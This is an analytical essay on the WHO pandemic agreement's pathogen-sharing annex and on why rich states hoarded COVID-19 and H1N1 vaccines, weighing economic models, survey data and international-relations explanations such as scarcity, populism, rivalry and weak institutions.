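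Chinese scientists' early release of the genome helped companies start on vaccines within days, and restricting access to the database might have delayed them. But a country that has already published a sequence has no bargaining power left. James Love, of the non-profit Knowledge Ecology International, proposes leaving the data open and requiring a contract when a company wants to sell a product based on it. Sangeeta Shashikant, of the Third World Network, objects that a company could refuse if the WHO approached it five years later. KBIA's *There's a global pandemic treaty that's signed -- and in 'limbo.'* (2026) reports both arguments, though its title wrongly calls the treaty signed.

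Talks have continued since July 2026 without agreement. The eighth round, from 14 to 18 September, covered which laboratories and databases should take part and how to define a "pathogen with pandemic potential". *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026), written for the Third World Network, describes a calm mood and some convergence but no consensus. World leaders at the UN then adopted a declaration calling for the talks to be concluded. *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that Algeria, speaking for the African states, again asked for the federated model when the ninth round opened on 2 November.

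That round ended on 13 November with what its Brazilian co-chair called significant progress, including on sharing benefits within a legally binding system. Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* lists three more rounds, in January, February and March, and WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) keeps May 2027 as the target. Even if member states meet it, 60 of them must ratify the agreement before it takes effect. The nine rounds are some evidence that governments think design matters, since few would negotiate that long over a text they expected everyone to ignore.

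The United States, which left the WHO, takes no part in the talks. It has been signing bilateral agreements instead, some of which exchange pathogen data for health aid. Suerie Moon, who co-directs a global health centre in Geneva, compares these deals to termites in a house that is still being built. If an outbreak reaches ten countries, a manufacturer needs the sequence from only one of them, so a single country that has traded its data separately can weaken the bargaining position of the other nine. Each poor government may still gain by taking the aid, whatever the others do, which creates a prisoner's dilemma among the states that the annex is supposed to help. Pakistan's delegate disputed part of this in November, saying that finding a sequence somewhere is not the same as timely and lawful access to it. Samples of the virus itself are also harder to get than a sequence.

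## Why did the self-interest argument for sharing vaccines fail to persuade rich states?

Poorer countries want the Pandemic Agreement to bind vaccine makers in advance partly because persuasion failed in 2021. The WHO, the IMF and many economists told rich governments that sharing vaccines would make their own countries safer and richer, but few governments acted on this while doses were scarce. By the end of 2021, high-income countries had vaccinated 75 to 80 per cent of their people and low-income countries less than 10 per cent, according to *Global COVID-19 Vaccine Inequity*. High-income countries had given roughly 169 doses per 100 people, compared with 11 in low-income countries.

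### Two versions of the argument

The slogan for the self-interest argument was "no one is safe until everyone is safe", and both Tedros and Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, used versions of it. It rests on two separate claims.

One self-interest argument for sharing vaccines is about trade. Where the virus is still spreading, people stay at home and buy less, and factories produce less because workers are ill or the government has closed them. Vaccinated countries then lose customers and run short of parts.

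The other self-interest argument is that new variants, which may spread faster or evade the vaccines, can emerge wherever the virus is still circulating and then reach countries that thought their epidemic was over.

### What the trade models found

The earliest well-known estimate dates from late 2020, before any rich country had approved a vaccine. In its journal version, *COVID-19 and the Cost of Vaccine Nationalism*, Hafner, Yerushalmi and colleagues (2022) modelled a world economy in which countries trade with and invest in one another. They assumed that five high-contact sectors (hospitality, recreation, retail and wholesale, transport, and health and social care) would stay depressed wherever people had no vaccine. They then compared output in this scenario with output if every country had vaccinated enough people to return to normal.

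RAND Europe's *COVID-19 and the cost of vaccine nationalism* gives yearly GDP losses by country, in billions of dollars.

| | Nobody has a vaccine | Only the countries developing vaccines have them | Other high-income countries have them too | Only the poorest countries go without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | 3,449 | 1,232 | 292 | 153 |
| EU | 983 | 311 | 76 | 40 |
| United States | 480 | 127 | 30 | 16 |
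| China | 356 | 110 | 27 | 14 |
| Britain | 145 | 41 | 10 | 5 |

Hafner and colleagues estimated that if only the poorest countries had no vaccine, the high-income countries plus China, India and Russia would together lose $119 billion a year, with a range of $49 billion to $230 billion. Using Oxfam's estimate that vaccinating the poorest countries would cost about $25 billion, they calculated a return of $4.80 on each dollar spent. They give the range as $1.90 to $12.60, although $230 billion divided by $25 billion gives a return of only $9.20.

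*The Economic Case for Global Vaccinations* (Çakmaklı, Demiralp and colleagues, 2021) produced much larger estimates. It combined a model of how infections spread with OECD data on trade among 35 industries in 65 countries. In the model, a vaccine ends a country's domestic losses at once, but the country still suffers when its trading partners do. The study included imports, which earlier studies had mostly left out, as well as exports.

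Çakmaklı and colleagues' results depend heavily on how easily firms can replace a missing supply. For example, a builder may import steel from an unvaccinated country while a carmaker imports it from a vaccinated one. In the strictest version of the model, the builder cannot use any of the carmaker's steel and has to stop work. They defend this assumption by saying that firms cannot rebuild supply chains within a year, but accept that switching would reduce the losses later.

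| Scenario for 2021 | Loss to the world | Loss to countries with early vaccine access |
|---|---|---|
| Poorer countries get no vaccine | $2.9–4.3 trillion | $0.5–1.6 trillion |
| The same, but they lock down when intensive care fills up | $1.5–6.1 trillion | $0.2–2.6 trillion |
| They lock down, and vaccinate half their people by the end of the year | $1.8–3.8 trillion | $0.4–1.9 trillion |

Even the lowest of these losses to the vaccinated countries is far above the $27.2 billion that Çakmaklı and colleagues give as the cost of making and distributing vaccines globally. They call the vaccinated group "advanced economies", but it includes China and Russia. The International Chamber of Commerce, a business organisation with an interest in open trade, paid for the study. *Estimates of the Global Burden of COVID-19* puts the return to advanced economies at $28 for each dollar they spent vaccinating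 others.

### The IMF plan

In May 2021 two IMF economists put figures on the self-interest argument. In *A Proposal to End the COVID-19 Pandemic*, Agarwal and Gopinath (2021) called for every country to vaccinate at least 40 per cent of its people by the end of that year and 60 per cent by the middle of 2022. They estimated that this would cost about $50 billion, of which at least $35 billion should be grants, and would produce gains of about $9 trillion by 2025. Advanced economies would receive over 40 per cent of those gains and would also collect about $1 trillion in extra taxes. They wrote that this might be "the highest-return public investment ever". Georgieva, who ran the IMF, repeated the main figures with Gopinath and Agarwal in a blog post of the same title (Georgieva, Gopinath and Agarwal 2021).

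The $50 billion plan is good evidence that ending the pandemic sooner was worth a great deal, but weaker evidence of what a donated dose was worth to the donor. Dividing the projected gain of $9 trillion by $50 billion gives a return of 180 to 1, but that ratio covers much more than sharing vaccines. The $9 trillion comes from separate IMF research on what the world would gain from doing better against the virus in every way, with tests and treatments as well as vaccines. Part of the rich countries' share comes from greater confidence at home once the pandemic ends. About $30 billion of the $50 billion was for testing, treatment, public health measures and preparing to deliver vaccines, and the extra grant for COVAX was only $4 billion.

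### Would one rich state have profited by paying alone?

If one rich state stood to gain more than the whole cost of sharing vaccines, free riding should not have been a problem. This is the test for a dominant state in hegemonic stability theory.

On RAND Europe's estimates, no single country would have gained by paying alone to vaccinate the poorest countries. The United States would have spent $25 billion to avoid a loss of $16 billion, and would have come out ahead only if those countries had otherwise gone without vaccines for more than about 19 months. The EU as a whole would have gained $15 billion by paying the full amount, because it stood to lose $40 billion, but that loss would have been divided among 27 member states. Germany produces about a quarter of the EU's output, so its share would have been roughly $10 billion. On these estimates, each government had a reason to wait for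 others to pay.

On the other estimates, a large rich economy could fairly easily have recovered the whole cost of a global programme by itself. If the American share of the losses in Çakmaklı and colleagues' model was the same as in RAND Europe's table, about 13 per cent, the United States would have lost between about $27 billion, almost exactly the cost of vaccinating everyone, and about $350 billion. On the IMF's figures, any country that received more than 5 per cent of the extra tax revenue would have recovered the whole $50 billion through its own treasury. The United States, Japan and Germany would all have received that much if revenue was proportional to the size of their economies.

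So free riding can explain the refusal only if governments believed the smallest estimate. Even under that estimate, the EU and the United States could have covered the $25 billion by themselves and both benefited. If they had split it in proportion to their losses, the EU would have paid $18 billion and gained $22 billion, and the United States would have paid $7 billion and gained $9 billion. Governments regularly negotiate much harder bargains, so they could have reached this one.

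There are signs that donors worried about whether others would contribute. President Biden's government at first released only half of its $4 billion for COVAX and held back the rest to press other donors to pay. But this dispute was about money, and rich states were much more willing to give money than doses, even though they gave less than the ACT-Accelerator asked for.

### Doses were scarcer than money

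The models compare the benefit of vaccinating poor countries with the price of making and delivering the vaccine. In February 2021 that price left out what rich states would give up, because each dose sent abroad left one fewer for people at home. Factories in the EU could not make enough even for the EU, partly because it had invested relatively little in production and had accepted loose guarantees from manufacturers, as Jit, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues (2021) explain in *Multi-country collaboration in responding to global infectious disease threats*.

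RAND Europe estimates that the United States loses $480 billion a year when nobody has a vaccine and $127 billion a year when the countries developing vaccines have them. The difference is $353 billion a year, or about $29 billion a month. Vaccinating the poorest countries is worth $16 billion a year to the United States. If giving doses away had delayed the American campaign by a month, the delay might have cost the country more than leaving the poorest countries unvaccinated for a year. The true cost of a month's delay is lower, because some of the $353 billion comes from vaccination in Europe and China, but probably not low enough for an early donation to pay off.

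Epidemiological modelling also suggests that sharing vaccines could have meant more infections or longer restrictions in rich countries. In *Retrospectively modeling the effects of increased global vaccine sharing*, Moore, Hill and colleagues (2022) fitted a model of the virus to data from 152 countries. They estimated that full sharing in 2021 would have prevented about 1.3 million deaths, and about 3.8 million if rich countries had also kept their restrictions for longer. Without those longer restrictions, infections could have risen in the countries that gave up doses. Ministers who had promised voters that vaccines would end lockdown would have found it hard to justify both sharing doses and keeping restrictions.

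Sharing the available doses equally would not have ended the pandemic either. Italia, Della Rossa and Dercole (2023) found in *Model-informed health and socio-economic benefits of enhancing global equity and access* that the world needed to vaccinate at least 32 per cent more people even if every country got doses in proportion to its population. Without redistribution, it would have needed 60 per cent more vaccination. In the best case, with equal sharing, rich countries would have vaccinated 36 per cent fewer people than they did, and poor countries 60 per cent more.

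More money could have produced more doses, but only if it came early. The IMF plan included $8 billion to build capacity for a billion extra doses by early 2022, paid in advance even though the doses might not be needed. A similar sum in mid-2020 would have been far more useful, but nobody knew then which vaccines would work, and rich governments were spending on their own factories first.

By about the summer of 2021, scarcity was no longer a good reason for rich states not to share vaccines. Agarwal and Gopinath estimated that the United States had 80 million surplus doses in April and would have about 350 million by August. They also estimated that eight rich buyers, treating the EU as one, together had about a billion more courses than they needed to vaccinate three quarters of their people. Donating half of that surplus in 2021 would have brought every country close to 40 per cent coverage.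 In June, the G7 countries promised 870 million doses, but planned to deliver them over a year, with half by the end of 2021. Some doses arrived too close to their expiry date for poorer countries to use, and UNICEF said those countries had turned down more than 100 million doses in December alone.

### A certain cost and a modelled benefit

Çakmaklı and colleagues presented their results at a WHO press briefing on 26 January 2021, so governments almost certainly knew of the argument. That week Britain was recording more than 1,000 deaths a day from COVID-19. The old people waiting for appointments were identifiable voters, whereas the export orders that British firms would lose because Malawi had no vaccine were estimates from a model.

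The size of the loss was also uncertain. Studies available in 2021 put rich countries' yearly losses anywhere between $49 billion and $2.6 trillion, depending mostly on how easily firms could find other suppliers. The revised version of *The Economic Case for Global Vaccinations* presents upper and lower bounds for that reason. If the true figure was near the bottom of the range, it was small. An American loss of $16 billion is less than 0.1 per cent of GDP. Hafner and colleagues acknowledge that the total looks modest next to what governments were already spending to support their economies. They meant that helping was cheap, but the comparison also implies that rich states could refuse to help at little cost.

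Some of the predicted harm did happen. In the summer of 2021 Delta closed factories in Vietnam and Malaysia, and Toyota said it would cut its worldwide production for September by 40 per cent, partly because parts from South-East Asia had not arrived. But output in advanced economies still grew by more than 5 per cent that year. The loss in the models was only the extra growth these economies might have had if everyone had been vaccinated, and ministers and voters could not see that loss as they could see the recovery.

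### What Delta and Omicron showed

The self-interest argument about variants was easier to explain to the public, and for a few months events seemed to confirm it. *Vaccine nationalism will persist* gives Delta, first found in India, as an example of how the uneven rollout could let more infectious strains develop and spread. Delta spread to almost every country in 2021 and caused new waves of illness in countries that had already vaccinated most adults.

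Delta's origin is poor evidence for the argument, however. The earliest samples date from October 2020, before any country had begun mass vaccination, so no sharing scheme could have prevented it. Alpha, the dominant variant before Delta, emerged in England. Wider vaccination could have slowed Delta's spread and reduced deaths from it.

Omicron is a better case for the self-interest argument because it appeared in November 2021, when rich countries had been vaccinating for almost a year. Scientists in Botswana and South Africa reported it when South Africa had fully vaccinated only about a quarter of its people. But that same week South Africa had asked Pfizer and Johnson & Johnson to delay deliveries because it had more doses than people willing to take them. Nobody knows how Omicron arose. One leading explanation is a long infection in a single person with a weak immune system, which high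 national coverage would make less likely but could not rule out. Omicron also infected many vaccinated people, so a fully vaccinated world would still have had a large wave.

So Omicron supports the general claim that a new variant can appear anywhere and reach everyone, but it doesn't show that donated doses would have stopped this one. It also showed how well rich states could cope. Vaccinated people still caught the virus, but a booster dose restored much of their protection against severe illness. The IMF plan had warned that a new variant might put the world "back to the starting line", but Omicron did not. Even so, the United States was recording more than 2,000 deaths a day in early 2022.

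The United States, Britain and the EU also restricted travel from southern Africa within days of the Omicron announcement, but laboratories in the Netherlands later found the variant in samples taken before the first flights were stopped. Boosters were more reliable protection, but only countries with enough doses could offer them.

Variants gave rich governments a reason to hoard vaccines as well as a reason to share them. Agarwal and Gopinath anticipated this in one of their scenarios, in which a variant makes vaccines less effective and high-income countries respond by giving every vaccinated adult a booster and vaccinating children. This diverts about 425 million courses from 91 poorer countries and lowers their coverage at the end of 2021 from 26 per cent to about 10 per cent.

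The free-riding problem is also worse for variants than for trade. Suppose there is a 40 per cent chance that a dangerous variant will appear next year, and that it would cost each rich country $100 billion. If one country's donations alone lower the chance to 38 per cent, it can expect to save $2 billion. If every rich country donates and the chance drops to 20 per cent, each can expect to save $20 billion. A country might well refuse to donate $5 billion worth of doses in the first case and agree in the second. These numbers are invented, and nobody has good real ones, which is another reason why the argument was hard to act on, even for governments that agreed with it.

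### Did voters stand in the way?

Governments also had reason to think their voters wanted them to keep the vaccine. *Building mass support for global pandemic recovery efforts in the United States* reports an April 2021 survey in which 67 per cent of Americans wanted the country to have enough doses for its own people, even if people in developing countries had to wait longer. The Pew Research Center had found almost the same result in February.

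People gave more generous answers when researchers asked them to weigh nationality against need. *How should COVID-19 vaccines be distributed between the Global North and South* describes an experiment in which Germans and Americans chose between potential recipient countries. They strongly favoured countries with more deaths and fewer intensive care beds, even when they had to imagine that they or a vulnerable relative were still waiting for a dose. In a different German survey, people preferred a vaccine alliance made up only of EU members, and they were more willing to join an alliance when it cost households less and when more Germans had already been vaccinated.

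Voters were probably more willing than their governments to pay for sharing vaccines. In *Public support for global vaccine sharing in the COVID-19 pandemic*, Geissler, Hartmann and colleagues (2022) surveyed more than 10,000 people in Germany in 2021. Most objected to the unequal distribution of vaccines, and they supported contributions about as large as those of the most generous country, though probably less than a worldwide campaign needed. In *Public support in the United States for global equity in vaccine pricing*, Chan, Datt and colleagues (2022) found that the most popular system among Americans was one in which poorer countries paid less for vaccines and manufacturers still made a profit.

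The surveys suggest that voters would have accepted generous funding at any time, and dose donations once most people at home had been offered a vaccine. Governments did something close to this, but not necessarily because voters wanted it. They signed most of the contracts for early doses in 2020, before these surveys, and leaders who think the public will not wait have a strong incentive not to ask them to. People who only imagine a relative waiting for a vaccine may also be more willing to share doses than people whose relatives are actually waiting. According to the six-country study, no earlier experiment had sampled only people who had not yet had their first dose.

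### Did the moral case persuade better?

Some advocates deliberately avoided the moral argument. Çakmaklı and colleagues said they were making their case "not from a moral standpoint but from an economic one", presumably because they thought governments would listen to an economic argument. Tedros made both arguments. On 18 January 2021 he warned that the world was on the brink of a "catastrophic moral failure", and said that people in the poorest countries would lose their lives and livelihoods as a result.

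The moral case for sharing vaccines doesn't depend on the claim that sharing makes everyone safer. Low-income countries have younger populations, which lowers their risk, but *Causes and costs of global COVID-19 vaccine inequity* notes that infected people there were often more likely to die than people of the same age elsewhere because they could not get good care. The pandemic also disrupted treatment for HIV and malaria and routine childhood vaccination. A government can accept all this and still think it owes more to its own citizens. Most ethicists who wrote about vaccines accepted some preference for citizens and debated how far it could go. Ezekiel Emanuel and colleagues proposed in 2021 that a government could keep doses until deaths at home fell to about the level of a flu season, and should then share the rest.

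Economic self-interest and saving lives are reasons to send vaccines to different places. In RAND Europe's table, the United States loses $127 billion a year if only the countries developing vaccines have them. Vaccinating other high-income countries, which in the table include Mexico, Canada, Japan and Brazil, reduces that loss by about $97 billion. Vaccinating middle-income countries saves another $14 billion, and the poorest countries account for the remaining $16 billion. An American government that believed the model and cared only about its own economy would have started with its neighbours and big trading partners. In March 2021 the United States lent Mexico and Canada about 4 million AstraZeneca doses, which its own regulator had not approved. A government that cared most about saving lives would have sent many of them elsewhere.

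A few governments acted early, and they appealed mainly to solidarity. President Emmanuel Macron of France proposed in February 2021 that Europe and the United States send 3 to 5 per cent of their doses to Africa, though he also mentioned Chinese and Russian influence there. In April France became the first country to donate doses from its own supply through COVAX, sending about 100,000 to Mauritania. These early donations were tiny. Large donations began in the summer, after most adults in the donor countries had been offered a vaccine, so neither solidarity nor self-interest seems to have persuaded governments to give many doses until they could easily spare them.

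There is some evidence that the moral appeal worked better on the public. Geissler and colleagues attribute most of the support they found in Germany to concern for people in other countries, and less of it to worry about the health risks of leaving them unvaccinated. Chan and colleagues found that telling Americans about fairness and profitability in vaccine pricing raised support for lower prices in poorer countries, but because people received both kinds of information, fairness may not explain the whole increase.

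Governments faced a fairly clear choice between boosters and sharing in August 2021, when Tedros asked them to hold off on boosters until every country had vaccinated at least 10 per cent of its people. By then rich countries had vaccinated most of those at high risk, so waiting would have been a much smaller sacrifice than sharing doses in February. The White House replied the same day that this was a "false choice", because the United States could give boosters and donate doses at the same time. In November Tedros said that the number of boosters given worldwide each day was six times the number of first and second doses given in low-income countries.

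## Which explanation fits the record best?

The White House cancelled the American withdrawal from the WHO in January 2021, then turned down Tedros's appeal on boosters that August. It supported the organisation but would not follow its advice on vaccines. Most of the five explanations fit one of these positions better than the other, so the useful cases for comparing them are those where their predictions differ.

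| Explanation | Cooperation should vary with | What would count against it | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| No state led | Whether the most powerful state can and will bear the cost | Cooperation fails under a willing leader, or succeeds without one | International system |
| Rivalry | How much two powers fear each other's gains, and how easily a gain becomes power | Rivals share something useful for war, or allies refuse each other | International system |
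| Nationalist-populist governments | Who governs | Other governments behave the same way | Domestic politics |
| Blame-shifting | Anger at home, and a foreign target that voters will believe in | Cooperation breaks down before leaders blame anyone | Domestic politics |
| Weak institutions | Whether rules, money and staff exist for a task | States break strong rules, or cooperate without any | Institutions |

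Hegemonic stability theory is the easiest explanation to protect from contrary evidence, because its defenders can say that any leader that failed to secure cooperation was unwilling to lead. A fair test needs evidence of willingness other than the outcome, such as what the leader had promised.

### The American change of government

On 20 January 2021, Joe Biden, who was friendly to international organisations, replaced Donald Trump, a nationalist-populist. The United States kept its wealth, its rivalry with China and its position in the same global institutions.

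| Policy | Under Trump | Under Biden |
|---|---|---|
| WHO membership | Notice of withdrawal, due to take effect on 6 July 2021 | Retracted the notice on 20 January |
| COVAX membership | Refused in September 2020 | Announced on 21 January |
| Money for COVAX | Congress set aside $4 billion in December 2020 | Promised $2 billion on 18 February and the rest in stages |
| Vaccine doses | Americans first | Americans first until June, apart from about 4 million doses for Canada and Mexico |

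On his first day in office, Biden retracted the US notice of withdrawal from the World Health Organization (Biden, 2021, *Letter to His Excellency António Guterres*). Little else had changed overnight, so the decision must have depended on who was president.

The money for COVAX is weaker evidence that the president mattered. The first $2 billion came from funds that Congress had approved in December 2020 with votes from both parties, according to the White House's *President Biden to Take Action on Global Health through Support of COVAX* (2021). Trump signed the bill while his administration was still refusing to join COVAX, so American legislators were willing to pay for a global programme before Biden took office.

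Trump's and Biden's policies on sharing vaccine doses were nearly the same. Trump's executive order of 8 December 2020, *Ensuring Access to United States Government COVID-19 Vaccines* (White House), gave Americans priority and put off foreign access until there was enough vaccine at home. On 10 March 2021 Biden said he would take care of Americans first and share any surplus (Reuters, *Biden says Americans will be first to get vaccines*, 2021). Both administrations also ordered hundreds of millions more doses than the country could use, in case some vaccines failed (BloombergQuint, *Biden Gets U.S. Into Vaccine Diplomacy Race as Stockpiles Rise*).

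American policy changed when the vaccine supply grew. On 3 June, with 63 per cent of American adults at least partly vaccinated, the White House (2021) said it had secured enough vaccine for everyone in the country and announced where the first 25 million donated doses would go. These were part of a promised 80 million, equal to 13 per cent of what American factories would have made by the end of that month. The government also stopped using the Defense Production Act to give three vaccine makers priority over other customers for supplies. By then COVAX had delivered only 76 million doses, and the WHO's African office said shipments to the continent had nearly stopped.

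Populism explains the WHO and COVAX decisions well but the hoarding of doses badly. The leadership explanation doesn't account for the hoarding either, because the United States was willing to lead again from January 2021 and poor countries still waited for vaccines. But American leadership did help once there were doses to spare. On 10 June Biden promised to buy and donate 500 million Pfizer doses, more than half of the 870 million that the G7 countries pledged that week. Welsh calls the G7 pledges the first significant departure from the "my country first" approach, though the world needed an estimated 11 billion doses.

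Rivalry between the United States and China had not eased, and it better explains their direct dealings. An essay in the online magazine Think Global Health predicted that Washington would find it hard to work with Beijing even after returning to multilateralism, and China's rejection in July 2021 of a second study of the virus's origin fits that prediction.

Blame-shifting fits the United States' return to the WHO in January 2021 about as well as populism does. Biden could blame his predecessor for the deaths of 2020 and did not need a foreign culprit. The return does not help us choose between the two explanations, because Trump was both a populist and the leader who needed someone to blame. His second order to leave the WHO, in January 2025, is more helpful. He had just won an election, no pandemic was under way, and he could not run for a third term. He had much less blame to escape than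 in 2020, though his order still cited the WHO's handling of COVID-19. This points more towards his nationalism than towards electoral fear.

### The influenza pandemic of 2009

When H1N1 influenza began spreading around the world in April 2009, Barack Obama was US president, US relations with China were calmer than in 2020, and the 2005 International Health Regulations were already in force. If populism or rivalry caused vaccine hoarding, there should have been much less of it in 2009.

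Countries in the northern hemisphere had ordered more than a billion doses of swine flu vaccine by 18 August 2009, according to a WHO count reported in AFP's *Swine flu vaccine orders pass one billion* (2009). Greece, the Netherlands, Canada and Israel had each ordered two doses for every inhabitant. *US Public Support for Vaccine Donation to Poorer Countries* by Kumar, Quinn and colleagues (2012) describes other orders.

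| Buyer | Doses ordered | Population | What happened to the vaccine |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 250 million | About 300 million | 61 million people vaccinated by 11 January 2010, with 25 million doses then ready for the WHO |
| Canada | 50 million | 33 million | About 45 per cent of people vaccinated by January 2010; 5 million doses offered after the second wave ended |
| France | 94 million | About 64 million | About 5 million people vaccinated; half the order cancelled in January 2010 |

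Fidler (2010) writes in *Negotiating Equitable Access to Influenza Vaccines* that rich countries bought virtually all the vaccine that companies could make. The August figure is less extreme, since the WHO expected about 3 billion doses over the following year. But rich countries were due to receive their doses first, and production ran late. That September, 85 of the WHO's 193 members said they had no access to the vaccine, according to International Business Times' *H1N1 vaccine production far less than forecast*.

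The United States tried to lead during the 2009 H1N1 pandemic. On 17 September it promised a tenth of its vaccine to the WHO, and eight other countries, including Britain, France and Brazil, made similar promises. Six weeks later production problems had left Americans short, and the health secretary, Kathleen Sebelius, said that nobody abroad would get the vaccine until every American at risk could have it. Fidler points out that the promises came only after trials had shown that one dose was enough for an adult, which doubled the supply, and after the virus had turned out to be mild.

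The first donated doses to reach a developing country arrived in Mongolia in January 2010, about three months after vaccination began in the United States. By June, donors had pledged 200 million doses and the WHO had shipped about 38 million (CIDRAP News' *WHO* (2010)). The WHO declared the pandemic over in August. By October, it had shipped 78 million doses to 77 countries (*PIPDeploy*).

These events rule out populism and great-power rivalry as necessary causes of vaccine hoarding. Friendly governments competed with one another. Australia told its manufacturer, CSL, to supply Australians before exporting to the United States, and Canada gave its contract to a Canadian firm because it feared that other countries would block exports. Blame did not cause the hoarding either. Obama did not quarrel with Mexico or the WHO over the virus, but his government still kept the vaccine at home.

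The leadership explanation also fits the record poorly. In 2009 the most powerful state was rich, was on good terms with the WHO and had publicly promised to share, yet it delayed keeping that promise at the first shortage. Defenders of the theory can say that it wasn't willing enough, but the theory then requires a leader willing to put foreigners ahead of its own citizens in an epidemic, which no large state did in either pandemic.

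The institutional explanation holds up better, because in both 2009 and 2020 no binding rule governed how states should divide a new vaccine. COVAX, which had no equivalent in 2009, allows a rough test of what an institution could add. Its first doses reached Ghana on 24 February 2021, eleven weeks after Britain began vaccinating, so poor countries waited almost as long as in the 2009 pandemic. But by early December 2021 it had distributed 617 million doses, eight times the total for 2009 and 2010. Demand was also much greater because COVID-19 was far deadlier, but COVAX probably did more to increase the number of doses poor countries received than to shorten their wait.

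Governments had argued over a binding rule for sharing vaccines before COVID-19, so its absence was not an oversight. In the influenza talks that began in 2007, developing countries wanted a binding contract that would give them vaccines in return for virus samples. Rich states resisted, reportedly because they feared losing their right to place advance orders. In 2011 WHO members adopted a framework for influenza, with a planned stockpile of 150 million doses of H5N1 vaccine, but it did not cover coronaviruses.

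### The same governments, different tasks

In April 2020 the Trump administration tried to keep respirators from going to Canada while the Federal Reserve stood ready to lend Canada's central bank unlimited dollars. German researchers gave the world one of the first tests for the virus in January, but in March Germany held back masks from its neighbours. Fixed features of a country or of the world, such as the president's ideology or the distribution of power, cannot by themselves explain generosity and hoarding in the same month.

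Scientists cooperated more than usual. In the first five months of 2020, the share of research papers with authors in more than one country was above its historical average, and American and Chinese scientists continued to work together, according to an analysis cited by Jit and colleagues. Central banks in the G7 countries added $7 trillion to their assets in eight months, according to Think Global Health, more than double their combined increase after the 2008 crisis. Officials described this as "correlation without coordination". Each bank helped the others by protecting its own economy, which falls short of cooperation in Welsh's sense.

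Rivalry explains why the two powers would share a genome more readily than vaccine technology, but not why allies went short of masks.

The institutional explanation fits COVID-19 less well than it fits 2009. The IMF had rules and staff, and it lent quickly. But scientists shared data with almost no binding rules, while trade in medical goods broke down even though trade had some of the most detailed law of any field and the WTO to oversee it. WTO rules made an exception for critical shortages, which dozens of governments used. An institution's strength seems to matter less than whether its rules still bind states during a shortage.

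Scarcity fits this comparison best, because only the medical goods ran short at home.

### Is scarcity enough?

This suggests a sixth answer, that a government short of vaccine will serve its own people first, whoever leads it, because it owes them more than it owes anyone else. If so, the hoarding needs no special explanation from international relations theory. The timing of donations strongly supports this answer.

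| Government | Held back doses when | Released them when |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2009–10 | Production fell behind in October | Shortages had eased in January |
| Canada, 2009–10 | Canadians were short of vaccine | The second wave was over |
| India, 2021 | Infections rose in March | It resumed supplying COVAX in late November, long after the wave had passed |
| United States, 2021 | Most adults were still waiting | 63 per cent of adults had had a dose |

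Duty to citizens can also justify much of what the United States did. Emanuel and colleagues thought sharing should begin when deaths fell to the level of an average American flu season, which kills roughly 35,000 people, or about 200 a day over six months. On 3 June 2021 COVID-19 was still killing 363 Americans a day, so by that standard the United States was not late in sharing. However, any American adult could get a vaccine by then, and most of those dying had not had one, so keeping more doses in storage would have done little for them.

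The public did not insist on the strictest version of this duty. Kumar and colleagues surveyed 2,079 American adults in early 2010. They found that 56 per cent thought donating a tenth of the country's vaccine was right, 21 per cent wanted to give more and 16 per cent wanted to give none. Of those who would give some, 45 per cent wanted at-risk people abroad and at home to get the vaccine at the same time. Respondents might have been less generous the previous October, when Americans were queuing for it.

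Scarcity leaves several things unexplained:

- Governments ordered far more than they needed. Hedging against failed vaccines was sensible in 2020, but in June 2021 the United States still had about 60 million AstraZeneca doses awaiting clearance from its regulator, which had never authorised that vaccine for Americans.
- Countries facing the same shortage behaved differently. Some never restricted exports, and New Zealand included its Pacific neighbours in its purchases.
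- Some of the worst quarrels, such as those over the ceasefire resolution and WHO membership, involved nothing scarce.

Governments' fear that others would hoard made the shortage worse. Canada chose a domestic supplier in 2009 because it expected foreign export bans, and a government that expects others to hoard has good reason to order early and in excess. This is the coordination problem of the quarantine game. A binding rule could reassure states, so weak institutions are part of even the scarcity explanation.

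The 2021 shortage was also partly the result of a decade of free riding by governments. In July 2009 the WHO's vaccine advisers warned that a few industrialised countries would have most of the world's supply, and in 2010 Fidler called production capacity "woefully inadequate". Factories that sit idle until a pandemic are expensive and benefit many countries, so each government would like others to pay for them.

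### How the explanations combine

The failures of 2020 and 2021 fall into two groups. Scarcity and missing rules explain why many governments, including democracies and close allies of the countries that went short, hoarded goods. Leaders, rivalry and blame explain most of the quarrels over the WHO, the Security Council resolution and the name of the virus, which came mainly from the United States and China.

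A simple example shows why a change of leader affected some kinds of cooperation much more than others. Suppose a president loses 3 units of support at home by staying in the WHO, 10 by giving away scarce doses and 2 by giving away spare doses. A president who values helping other countries at 5 will stay in the WHO, keep the scarce doses and donate the spare ones, as Biden did. A president who values it at 1 will leave the WHO and donate no doses. Now suppose that, under a contract signed before the pandemic, a president would lose 8 by keeping the scarce doses. The first president now shares them, because 5 plus 8 is more than 10. The second still does not, because 1 plus 8 is less than 10, which illustrates why rules work best on governments that are already fairly willing to cooperate.

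The example doesn't show what Trump would have done with spare doses, since he left office before there were any. His national security adviser, Robert O'Brien, had promised that the United States would help "allies, partners, and others" once all Americans had the chance to be vaccinated.

Populism and nationalism also explain why a state able to lead was unwilling to do so, which hegemonic stability theory does not. In *Ordinary Patterns in an Extraordinary Crisis*, Johnson asks why resolute leaders overcame the usual resistance to international bodies in some past crises but not in this one, and suggests looking at party polarisation and fatigue with global leadership in the United States. The record since then supports her suggestion. American membership of the WHO has changed with each change of president since 2020, so party politics is a better guide to it than any shift in power.

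Rivalry made China the most useful target for blame, because voters who already saw it as a competitor could easily believe that it had caused the disaster. Blaming China then worsened the rivalry. Think Global Health describes a Trump administration divided over China until mid-March 2020, when Trump accepted a national lockdown and gave those who wanted to contain China a free hand. Over the next ten months, the administration took more measures against China than in the previous three years combined. So the pandemic caused some of the hostility that stopped the two powers from cooperating later in 2020.

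Neither populism nor great-power rivalry explains why states had kept the institutions weak. Johnson notes that when governments rewrote the health regulations after SARS, Brazil, Canada, China, India and Russia were among those that kept the WHO from getting real power over violators. These countries differed in wealth and political system, and had little in common except a wish to keep control in an emergency. Populist governments came to power in some of them only later.

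### The limits of one pandemic

In 2020 the United States had a populist president, a worsening rivalry with China and a November election. No statistical method can separate the effects of causes that occurred together in one country, and no other country had the same power to lead. Comparing policy before and after Biden took office in January 2021 helps explain decisions that changed immediately, but is less useful for later ones. By June, vaccines were plentiful in the United States and reported cases had fallen 94 per cent from their January peak, so Biden's vaccine donations could reflect his views, the supply or both.

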